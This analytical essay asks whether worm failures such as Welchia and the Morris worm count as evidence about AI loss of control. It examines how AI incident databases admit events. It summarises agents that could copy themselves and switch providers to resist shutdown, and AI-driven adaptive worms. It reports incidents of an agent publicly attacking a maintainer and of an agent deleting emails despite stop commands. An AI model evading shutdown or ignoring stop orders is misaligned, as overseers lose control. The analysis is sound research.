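# Whether failures of simple self-replicating software are read as evidence about AI risk

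## Replicating software, AI incidents and evidence about AI risk

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person acting at each step. Worms and other simple programs that run unattended have escaped their makers' control since the 1980s. The people who clean up afterwards usually classify these events as crime, fraud or malware (software made or used to harm, steal from or take over computers). Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence keep separate records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system played a part in harm, and a worm with no AI in it has no obvious place in those records. Yet some of what goes wrong with worms, above all that nobody can call them back, is also among the things these researchers fear from AI. This raises the question of when the failure of a simple program counts as evidence about AI risk, and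 what people lose or gain by counting it.

Welchia, also known as Nachi, was a worm that spread through Windows computers in August 2003, using the same flaw that another worm, Blaster, had used a week earlier. Welchia's author may have meant well. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reported that the worm downloaded Microsoft's fix from the company's website and installed it on each machine it entered. When many PCs on one network did this at once, the traffic brought the network down. Blaster had not harmed the US Navy's intranet, because the Navy's antivirus software recognised that worm. Welchia then slowed web services on 50,000 of the intranet's PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reported that the State Department, whose network carries visa checks, cut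 off traffic between its domestic and overseas offices while staff disinfected the machines.

Navy officials treated this as a security flaw that they had left open too long. Microsoft had released the patch a month before, but the Navy was still testing it. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the intranet project, wished it had gone out two days sooner. Officials elsewhere in government said much the same to Nextgov in *Attack of the worms* (2003), and one at the Department of Veterans Affairs called patch management there "horrendous". Welchia can also be classed as a crime. Larry Seltzer, a security editor at the trade publication eWeek, pointed out that fighting malware with malware is illegal whatever the motive, because the person doing it has no authority over other people's machines.

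A third reading concerned self-spreading software in general. Nicholas Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, told a security mailing list that the Navy outage should be the "final nail in the coffin" for worms released to do good. eWeek's *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* later reached the same conclusion. The security writer Bruce Schneier explained why in *Benevolent Worms*. A good way of distributing software lets people choose what they install, stop the installation halfway and remove the software afterwards. Each of those features makes a worm spread less well, so making a worm spread better makes it a worse tool for its stated purpose.

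All three readings fit the facts, but they lead to different remedies: patching faster, prosecuting the author, or no longer releasing programs that copy themselves and accept no further commands. Only the last reading has implications for systems that do not yet exist. Its relevance to AI depends on what a worm and an AI system have in common, which the vocabulary tends to obscure.

### Worms, agents and loss of control

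IEEE, the engineers' association, defines a worm as a complete program that runs by itself, and a virus as one that has to attach itself to another program or file to spread. Neither word implies malice. The US government definition in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Worm* requires only that the program be self-contained and spread copies of itself over a network. Vesselin Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, argued that malice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to be a virus. Most of the damage viruses had done by the time Bontchev wrote, in the 1990s, came from the time and money people spent removing them.

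Worms are one kind of crude autonomous system, which is software that acts without step-by-step human command but follows fixed rules and does not learn or reason. AI agents are different, at least in principle. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and reason.

How sharply self-replicating software can be separated from AI agents depends on the definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A worm that scans a network for open machines and copies itself onto them arguably qualifies. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues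 (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, require that an agent make plans and adapt when outcomes are uncertain, which excludes the worm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The Welchia worm would rate high on autonomy and close to zero on goal complexity and generality.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a sharper test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper's borderline case is a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would behave exactly as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same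 reasoning, whatever purpose Welchia had came from its author. If Microsoft's patch had wrecked every PC it touched, the worm would have kept installing it, while the author, warned in advance, would presumably have written something else.

This test does not cleanly separate worms from AI. Kenton and colleagues note that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) also fail it once training stops, because what they have learned is then frozen. A language-model agent is partly frozen too, though it can read an error message and try another approach within the same task.

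Two more terms are central to arguments about AI risk. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that reliably pursues its developers' aims stays controllable, but that developers might also keep control of a misaligned one through sufficient safety measures. A worm can show the reverse combination, doing what its author intends while outside the author's control. Welchia installed patches, as its author apparently wanted, but the author had no control over it once it was released.

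Most official definitions of loss of control exclude failures of simple self-replicating software. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise limits the term to general-purpose AI systems, and adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. However, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that definitions in the AI literature differ along several axes, and it found no definitive one in aviation, defence or nuclear safety either.

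In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control of things they care about whether or not a machine gains it. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has "existed for a long time". By this definition, both the worm's author and the Navy lost some control in August 2003, the Navy because it wanted working email and could not rely on it for a few days. A power cut would also count as a loss of control, so the definition alone is not enough to identify which losses are informative about AI.

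### When an event is evidence

An event supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. This is the core of what philosophers call Bayesian confirmation theory, which Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes as the most influential current approach to the subject. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor, and Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* recommends it as the measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. It enters the calculation by simple multiplication:

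odds after the event = odds before the event × (probability of the event if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

A factor of one means that the event leaves the odds where they were, however dramatic it was.

People often conflate two hypotheses when they discuss worms and AI together. The first is that people lose control of software that acts and copies itself, and that this happens often enough to plan for. The second is that intelligent systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some invented numbers show how Welchia could be much stronger evidence for the first than for the second. Suppose a well-meant patching worm has a 60% chance of bringing down large networks if the first hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor is 6, so someone who started at even odds should move to 6 to 1, or about 86%. For the second hypothesis, the chances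 might be 60% and 58%. The Bayes factor is then about 1.03, and the same person should move from 50% to about 51%.

The factor is small because whether future intelligent systems turn out to have unintended goals has almost no bearing on whether a few kilobytes of fixed instructions would flood a network in 2003. The slight connection is that programmers often fail to write down what they want, and AI developers have this difficulty too. The disputed part of the second hypothesis is whether a system able to understand what its makers meant would then do it. Welchia had no such ability, so its failure is not evidence either way on that question, though someone could still argue for a larger factor based on the difficulty programmers and AI developers share.

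Evidence about loss of control has to come from AI systems that can plan and model the people around them. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of such systems against eight properties that would matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for its quality and not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployment. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments lag behind the most advanced models. They also suspect that their sample leans towards striking positive findings, because they chose studies partly for their influence and null results attract less attention.

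A worm could provide evidence about at most one or two of those eight properties. It replicates by definition, but Uuk and colleagues divide replication by an AI model into getting a copy out and adapting to the new surroundings, and an ordinary worm does only the first.

The first hypothesis has a different weakness. After several decades of worms, hardly anyone doubts that people sometimes lose control of replicating programs, so one more case changes the odds very little. A new case is still useful for its details: how the program got loose, how long it ran and what finally stopped it. An entry that reads "malware, network outage" leaves those details out.

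### What a worm and an AI agent can share

Four kinds of failure do not require any intelligence, and nothing about intelligence rules them out.

- Miscalibrated copying, where a program makes more copies or more traffic than its surroundings can bear. Welchia did this, as the Morris worm had in 1988. An AI agent that launched too many copies of itself on rented servers could do it as well.
- No working off switch. Bontchev observed that an author who finds a bug in a virus after releasing it has almost no way to replace the copies already in circulation, some of which may be running on kinds of machine that did not exist when the author wrote it.
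- Persistence without an operator. A worm, in Schneier's description, keeps going until something halts it, and it makes no difference whether its author is still watching, has lost interest or is in prison.
- Badly specified rules. Microsoft warned in *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* that Welchia could install the patch improperly, leave the computer open to the very flaw it was meant to close, and get in the way of the genuine patch.

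*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that some AI agents already have what they need for the middle two. The files that distinguish one agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes of text, and the model runs elsewhere. Such an agent can therefore copy itself without moving the model, and it can switch to another model provider if one cuts it off. The post says that shutting down such an agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, depending mostly on where the agent runs and whether it relies on a model that anyone can download. For comparison, it cites Emotet, a malware network that police from eight countries acted against in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year. The comparison is limited because people can rebuild a criminal network, so its return is weak evidence of what the program would have done alone.

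Crude systems lack planning, adaptation and deception. The post similarly says that computer viruses copy themselves easily but have little agency or adaptability, while AI models have agency but are hard to copy because their files are enormous. Small agents that borrow a model can have agency and still be easy to copy. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, explains that traditional worms exploit flaws chosen in advance, so defenders can halt them by patching those flaws, whereas a worm driven by AI agents can work out a separate attack for each target.

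Many worms deceive people, but strategic deception, as Uuk and colleagues use the term, means that the system itself induces a false belief in order to bring something about. Sobig.F, which circulated in the same month as Welchia, mailed itself out under addresses it had found on the victim's hard drive, so that it seemed to come from a friendly sender. It does not count as strategic deception, because its author devised the trick and the worm only repeated it without variation.

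### How selection distorts the record

Most people learn about failures from collections such as the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, or the OECD's automated monitor of news reports. Each collection has its own rules for what to include. Even a rule that suits the collection's purpose can mislead readers who assume the contents are a representative sample.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 loss-of-control events happen, 80 involving crude software and 20 involving AI, and the editors of a database include 5% of the crude software events and 60% of the AI events.

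| | Events that happened | Share admitted | Entries in the database | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude software | 80 | 5% | 4 | 25% |
| AI | 20 | 60% | 12 | 75% |
| Total | 100 | | 16 | 100% |

AI appears to cause three quarters of the events when its true share is one fifth. The true odds of AI to crude software are 1 to 4, and an AI event is twelve times as likely to be admitted, so multiplying as before gives recorded odds of 3 to 1. Anyone who knew the two admission rates could recover the original 80 and 20 by dividing 4 by 0.05 and 12 by 0.6. In practice that is hard, because editors rarely count the events they never considered.

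The editors could fairly answer that a database of AI incidents is not meant to measure AI's share of any kind of event. That answers the objection to the 75% figure, but the omissions still cause problems. The 76 missing crude events bear mainly on the first hypothesis, so a reader who wants to know how replicating programs escape human control has 16 cases to study instead of 100. Readers may also mistake the 12 AI cases for a new kind of failure, because the close precedents are in the missing files.

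Suppose the editors of a second database make the opposite mistake. From the same 100 events, they include the same 12 that involved AI, but they also include 30 that involved only crude software, reasoning that it "acted autonomously", and label everything AI failure. The database now shows 42 AI failures, although only 20 of the 100 events were AI failures and 30 of the 42 involved no AI.

This does more harm to the second hypothesis than the raw count suggests, because Bayes factors multiply. If each genuine AI case independently favours the hypothesis of unintended goals by a factor of 1.2, twelve such cases together give a factor of about 9. A reader who trusts the label and applies 1.2 to all 42 cases gets roughly 2,100, even though the other 30 are ordinary malware whose real factor is close to one. Real incidents are seldom independent, so neither total should be taken literally,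 but the difference between them comes entirely from the labelling.

The mislabelled record would also make AI failures look easier to remedy than they are. If most of those 30 events were worms like Welchia, most "AI failures" in the database would have ended once somebody patched the machines, and a reader could reasonably conclude that AI safety mainly needs patching. Fixing one known vulnerability does much less against a program that picks a new way into each target.

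## How AI incident databases decide what to admit

The invented admission rates of 5% and 60% stand for real decisions that editors or software make each time a report of a failure arrives. The two most relevant collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An ordinary worm has almost no chance of entering either one, although both include events for which the case that AI was involved is not much stronger than it is for a worm.

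### Five questions and an imaginary worm

The editors of the AI Incident Database add to their rules for admission as cases come in. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* attributes this to continuing disagreement among computer scientists and philosophers about what artificial intelligence is, whereas aviation has clear definitions of accidents and incidents. By 2022, two years after the public launch, the review queue had filled up with reports of dangers that did not meet the criteria for an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed classifying these as "issues", a second tier like those already used in aviation and computer security. An incident is an event that caused or nearly caused harm, and an issue is a risk of such an event.

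*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules, version 2, dated October. The rules define AI by what a machine can do, regardless of how it does it, so a system doesn't have to learn to count as AI. The relevant capabilities are those people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification, perception, reasoning and the use of language. An AI system is the whole arrangement in which such a capability plays a meaningful part, and it can include sensors, fixed rules, mechanical parts and human operators.

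An editor then asks five questions about the incident, and it has to pass all of them. The table applies them to two imaginary worms. Both get into a hospital's network and lock staff out of patient records for two days, but one follows fixed rules and the other uses a language model to work out each attack.

| Question | Fixed-rule worm | Worm with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes | Yes |
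| Can the editor identify an AI system? | No | Yes |
| Did the AI system help cause the harm? | There is no AI system to ask about | Yes, if fixed attacks would probably have failed |
| Was there harm, or nearly? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes | Only if a source establishes that the worm used a model |

The fixed-rule worm is excluded only because it contains no AI. It clearly caused the outage, but the guide's but-for test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AI need not be the only cause, or even the main one, but the incident must involve some AI.

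The harm requirement is stricter than the hospital example suggests. Atherton and McGregor exclude service outages unless someone suffers a consequential effect, such as an interruption of emergency care, and they warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. Slow web services on 50,000 Navy PCs might therefore not have qualified Welchia for admission, even if it had contained a neural network.

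The fixed-rule worm's probe only checks for a reply that its author specified in advance, so it would be a stretch to admit the worm on the grounds that it perceives which machines are vulnerable. Some records already in the database rest on similar grounds, however. The worm could not be filed as an issue either, because an issue also has to involve an AI system. The database has no category for events that do not involve AI but are still instructive about it.

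A worm that uses a language model but never leaves the laboratory is also normally not admitted as an incident. Under the guide, editors should presume that a proof of concept, here a demonstration of a security weakness that nobody has exploited to do harm, is not an incident. They normally classify such a report as an issue, unless the demonstration endangered a real outside target. This rule is sensible for a database of harms but awkward for evidence on self-replication. Worms that escaped decades ago are already out of scope because they did not use AI, and the rule normally keeps laboratory worms that do use it from counting as incidents because they have harmed no one.

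The near-miss rule also leaves out most cases in which a safeguard worked as designed. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is admitted as a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event is usually left out. By the same logic, a worm with AI in it that spread uncontrolled until a stranger found a way to stop it could qualify, while one that halted on its author's command before doing damage would not. This matters for loss of control because the incident records can't be used to estimate how often off switches work.

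Atherton and McGregor also describe three lenses for viewing incidents: misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm; failure, where the system does something contrary to its task; and security, where an attacker exploits an AI system or the excessive permissions someone gave it. The lenses overlap and are not used to decide admission. Welchia would have fitted the failure lens quite well if it had been admitted.

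### Sorting the news by machine

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws on news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AIM keeps only events tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then uses the summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

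The models label each article in the same way, using its full text, and the most common label replaces the event's original one. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event is dropped. About 1,000 tagged events a day produce around ten entries, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30. In April 2026 the OECD listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID had collected by the previous autumn.

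The OECD defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An AI incident is an event in which such a system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hazard is an event in which it plausibly could. Laboratory demonstrations can count as hazards, and the OECD's incident monitor lists one for a worm that researchers in Toronto built.

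Each entry comes with a machine-written reason for its label, so readers can check how much the word "infers" limits what is admitted in practice. A good test is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passing a threshold. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) calls MCAS an AI system because it makes automated decisions from sensor data. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) also gives reasons for individual articles. The one under a Bloomberg story is that people can "reasonably" classify MCAS as AI because of its autonomous decision-making.

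A thermostat would meet the definition on those grounds, and so would a worm, which uses a reply from another computer to determine whether to copy itself there. The explanations are fairly loose readings of the OECD's definition, and the OECD does not endorse them as its official view, but they suggest that GPT-4o might well accept a story about a worm. The earlier step keeps such stories out, because Event Registry has to tag a story with an AI concept before it reaches GPT-4o. Stories rejected at that step leave no entry, so readers can inspect the reasons only for stories that were admitted.

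The two Boeing entries also show how AIM can count one disaster more than once. Both concern the same two crashes, but one covers an investigation into whether Boeing employees misled regulators, and the other covers the design changes regulators wanted before the plane flew again. AIM collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage will probably become a separate event. The AIID instead adds lawsuits and regulators' responses to the existing record. If a worm that stayed in the news for a year were tagged as AI, it could appear as a dozen incidents in AIM and one in the AIID.

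### What a reporter calls it

Both collections depend on public information. AIID editors prefer a regulator's notice or a court filing to a newspaper story when one is available, but most of the reports they receive originate in the press. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that the database over-represents events that grab attention or relate to current debates. Atherton and McGregor expect that it also over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language coverage. These are informed judgements, and neither work includes an estimate of the size of the effect. Measuring it would require comparing press coverage with an independent list of failures, perhaps from insurers or companies' internal logs.

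A reporter's choice of words affects admission more directly. Suppose malware spreads through a company's servers and the local paper simply calls it malware. Even if the attackers had used a language model to write each exploit, an AIID editor working from that story would have to leave the incident out, because at least one source must establish that an AI capability was involved. The story would probably never reach AIM. If the paper instead wrote "AI-powered malware" because a security vendor used the phrase, the story might get the tag that AIM needs, and the AIID's editors would have a claim of AI involvement to assess.

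Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors that a program does not become AI because an organisation calls it that, and that words like "agentic" are no substitute for evidence of what the system did. It is hard to see what similar safeguard could work for reports that omit AI's involvement, since an editor can't supply a claim the reporter never made. For cyberattacks, then, the AIID's rules probably do more to keep out false AI stories than to help editors find true ones that nobody recognised.

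Even with all the facts, editors would have plenty of room to disagree. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and picked out cases that were hard to fit to the editing rules. They tentatively grouped the difficulties under four headings but did not count how many records each one affected.

- Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped to brand families as fraudsters, and it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to families whose children went into care could be said to have stopped.
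- The same system can fail many people in nearly the same way, so editors have to choose between one record and thousands. The AIID's answer is the variant, a further event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.
- Some harm is visible only across a whole society, as when a recommendation algorithm shows claims of election fraud to the people most inclined to believe them.
- Facts about the system may be unavailable, or lost for good.

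The fourth problem affects the but-for test itself. No one can observe what would have happened without the AI, and Paeth and colleagues accept that it can be impossible to determine. They add that mandatory reporting would not solve this, since developers may also lack the relevant logs.

Worms would give editors all of these problems at once. Emotet came back within a year of a police operation against it, so it could count as one incident or two. Welchia's spread on the Navy's intranet could count as one incident or 50,000. Much of the harm from any worm is a few hours lost by each of a very large number of people. The worm's author, who knows what the program was for, is often never found. Admitting crude software would therefore take more than relaxing one rule, which is a fair practical reason for editors to be reluctant.

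### Old records with little or no AI in them

The AIID was less strict in its early years about whether an incident involved AI. CSET's analysts annotated 100 early records, and the database's *CSETv0* page summarises the results. They tagged 19 records "machine learning". That undercounts the records involving machine learning, because the tags were open-ended and an analyst could instead write "facial recognition" or "natural language processing", both of which usually rely on it. Still, the database clearly did not require machine learning for admission. The analysts marked 80 records as involving "cognition", but they defined that broadly, as making decisions.

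In a later round, CSET asked directly whether each incident involved an AI system. According to the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, AI can be hard to distinguish from ordinary automation or a set of expert rules, and annotators should answer "maybe" in such cases. Paeth and colleagues count 214 records annotated under this scheme. CSET's definition of AI harm requires an identifiable victim and a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents in information and communication met that definition, as did 21 of the 28 in transport. The figures do not separate records that failed for lack of AI from those that failed for lack of clear harm.

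Two of the oldest records in the AI Incident Database concern simple automation. *Incident 3* is the MCAS crash of October 2018, with the 2019 crash attached as a variant. CSET noted that nobody could tell whether MCAS used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. *Incident 27* is the Soviet nuclear false alarm of 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. An account reproduced in the database attributes the false alarm to a satellite that mistook sunlight on cloud tops for missile launches.

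In its note on the 1983 record, CSET states, "The system was not AI." On the same page, a machine classifier using a scheme from MIT lists AI as the main cause of the risk. The record also gives the harmed party as "All Life on Earth", and one of CSET's earlier labels classifies the Soviet early-warning system as outside the public sector.

The AI Incident Database still listed the MCAS crashes in June 2026, and its *Soviet Union* page still listed the false alarm in August. Version 2 of the guide is unlikely to lead to the removal of either record, because Atherton and McGregor apply it only to new records and to old ones under active revision, and they discourage piecemeal cleaning of the archive. Their priorities for old records are duplicates, vague labels and misplaced tags. An editor may remove a record if AI involvement can no longer be supported, but someone would have to pursue the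 removal.

An editor today could reasonably admit or reject either the MCAS record or the 1983 record. MCAS easily meets the criteria for harm, causation and evidence, but it may not count as AI. Comparing one sensor reading with a threshold is not much of a capability, and if that counted as perception, smoke alarms would qualify too. The 1983 system has a stronger claim to being AI than CSET's note suggests, because picking out missile launches in satellite data is a kind of classification, and version 2 does not require a particular method. It is less clear that the 1983 event qualifies as a near miss. Whatever prevented the harm has to be independent of the system and not a safeguard working as intended, but the guide allows human operators to be part of the system, and checking alarms was Petrov's job. A fixed-rule worm still seems to have a weaker claim to being AI than the 1983 system,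 though it is hard to say why its claim should be weaker than MCAS's.

An early decision to admit an incident can also spread to other databases. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, copied the MCAS record and credited the AIID, but did not include CSET's doubts about whether the software was AI.

### Two records from February 2026

Recent borderline cases look different because nearly all of them include an AI system, and the question is whether it did anything. OpenClaw is software for running AI agents, and people can extend it with add-ons called skills. Two of the entries on the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page date from the same fortnight.

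In record 1373, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent then reportedly researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. The AIID's summary doesn't identify the person running the agent or the underlying model, so it leaves open how much of this the operator had asked for. The attack was misuse if the operator ordered it and a failure otherwise, but the distinction hardly matters for admission because the AI did the research and writing in both cases.

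Record 1368 is about malicious skills. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender assessed about 17% of the skills in a sample as malicious. Many were copies of one another under slightly different names. They posed as useful tools. Some installed AMOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, while others searched for private keys and sent them to the attackers.

There is a good case that this second record should have been left out. AMOS Stealer is conventional malware and would have stolen the same things from anyone who got it from a fake download page. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to distinguish an AI system's role from ordinary cybersecurity failures. They would also exclude a case in which a company's AI programme leaked staff data through badly set access controls, because AI was the purpose of the programme but did not cause the leak.

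The answer depends on who ran the malicious commands. If the agent read a skill's instructions and carried them out with permissions its user had granted, then the attackers exploited the agent, and the security lens covers that. If users installed the skills by hand and the malware started by itself, the agent only served to lure users. The AIID's summary does not make clear which happened. It also opens with a percentage from a sample, and under version 2 a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events should be classified as an issue. Based on the summary alone, that classification would have been better.

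If the agent attacked Shambaugh unprompted, record 1373 is some evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Record 1368, the malware case, is almost no evidence about that and mainly confirms that people install software from strangers. Each still counts as one OpenClaw incident, as does record 1542, in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. Somebody studying loss of control would want record 1542 but would not need record 1368.

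The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) still have a reasonable case for breadth. There is no settled definition of AI to enforce, and they would rather find one by arguing over cases, so the database has invited people to submit an event whenever they are in doubt. The AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* adds that reasonable people will classify the same event differently, so the database holds several classification schemes instead of a single canonical one. Researchers who want only machine learning incidents can filter for them, but they can't recover records that an editor rejected. Hoffmann's findings also support breadth, because the harm in the database correlates only weakly with how capable the AI was, and many cases involve simple single-purpose systems.

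That argument works as long as people actually filter and the labels are good. The 1983 record gives some reason to doubt the labels, since whether it passes a filter for AI depends on whether the researcher uses CSET's label or MIT's. And if simple systems teach useful lessons and readers can filter, then adding a few well-chosen worms to the database would also do little harm, which the editors don't accept.

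### Other ways of dividing the same events

The best-known catalogue among security specialists is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each known software flaw a single identifier. Paeth and colleagues name it as an inspiration for the AIID. Unlike the AIID, which lists events, CVE lists flaws, so a worm appears in it only through the flaw it exploited, and two worms that exploited the same flaw, like Blaster and Welchia, share an entry. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. An ordinary worm belongs there only if it attacks an AI system. Neither catalogue is designed to record how a program escaped its author's control or what stopped it.

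The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AIID and uses a language model to relabel them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. *Incident View* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. However accurate its labels are, the tracker lacks any event that the AIID's editors rejected or never heard of.

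The bias also affects how to read the tracker's trends. MIT's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness, the category that includes both the MCAS crashes and the 1983 false alarm, fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, having risen sharply since 2022. With that many deepfakes entering the database, the share of robustness failures would have dropped even if their number had stayed the same, so the fall may not mean that AI systems have become more reliable.

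## The Morris worm of 1988

The first programs called worms were research tools. John Shoch and Jon Hupp built them around 1980 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, known as PARC, where about 100 computers often ran nothing but a memory test at night. They wanted to use those idle computers as one large machine. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as one computation running on several machines, with a segment of the program on each. If a segment stopped responding, the others found another idle machine and copied the program there. The worm could not force its way in, because a machine had to reply that it was idle and then accept a request to restart. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to local disks, so that colleagues would trust the worms with their computers. They used the worms to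 test the network and display a cartoon of the day, among other jobs.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. The next morning they found dozens of machines dead, and whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that it could load itself onto a new machine but not run there. The worm therefore remained incomplete and kept looking for more machines. Nobody could tell where the live segments were, and some of the computers were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about something like this. They sent a special packet over the network, and every segment halted, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

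Shoch and Hupp classified this as a control problem. They wrote that the hardest part of managing a worm was limiting its growth while keeping it stable, and they looked for other ways it could fail. For example, if someone unplugs the equipment between the two segments of a worm, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, there are two worms occupying four machines. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information, and had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly received nothing from the others. They also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", that could shrink or stop any worm above a set size. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month, although Shoch and Hupp admitted that they did not fully understand what made some worms unstable.

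### One copy in seven

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. According to the FBI's account of the case, in a copy hosted by MuckRock, Morris had been developing a program to spread "slowly and secretly", and he launched it from a computer at MIT to cover his tracks. The worm got into machines through flaws in two common programs, one for handling mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited the trust relationships often set up between machines on a local network. It deleted no files and stole no data, but its copies accumulated on each machine until the machine became extremely slow or crashed.

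Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, worked out why copies of the worm piled up by studying reconstructed versions of its code. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reports that a new copy normally checked whether another was already running on the same machine and, if so, one of the two was chosen at random to quit. This rule alone would have tended to leave one copy on each machine, but about one in seven copies skipped the check and kept running.

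If 70 more copies arrive on a machine that already has one, about 60 of them make the check. Each meeting eventually removes one of the two copies involved, so these 60 add nothing in the long run. The other ten or so, one in seven, skip the check and stay on the machine, guessing passwords and looking for new targets. Real machines faced arrivals on this scale. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) lists a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7.30 in the morning. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed permanently.

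Choosing a smaller fraction would only have delayed the overload. If every machine on a network already has the worm and each copy sends out one new copy an hour, the number of copies doubles every hour with no check and stays level with a perfect one. If one in seven new copies stays, the number grows by a seventh every hour, so it doubles in a little over five hours and is almost 25 times as large after a day. With one in seventy, it would still double about every two days. In this model, any fraction above zero eventually overloads the network unless something else limits how many copies arrive.

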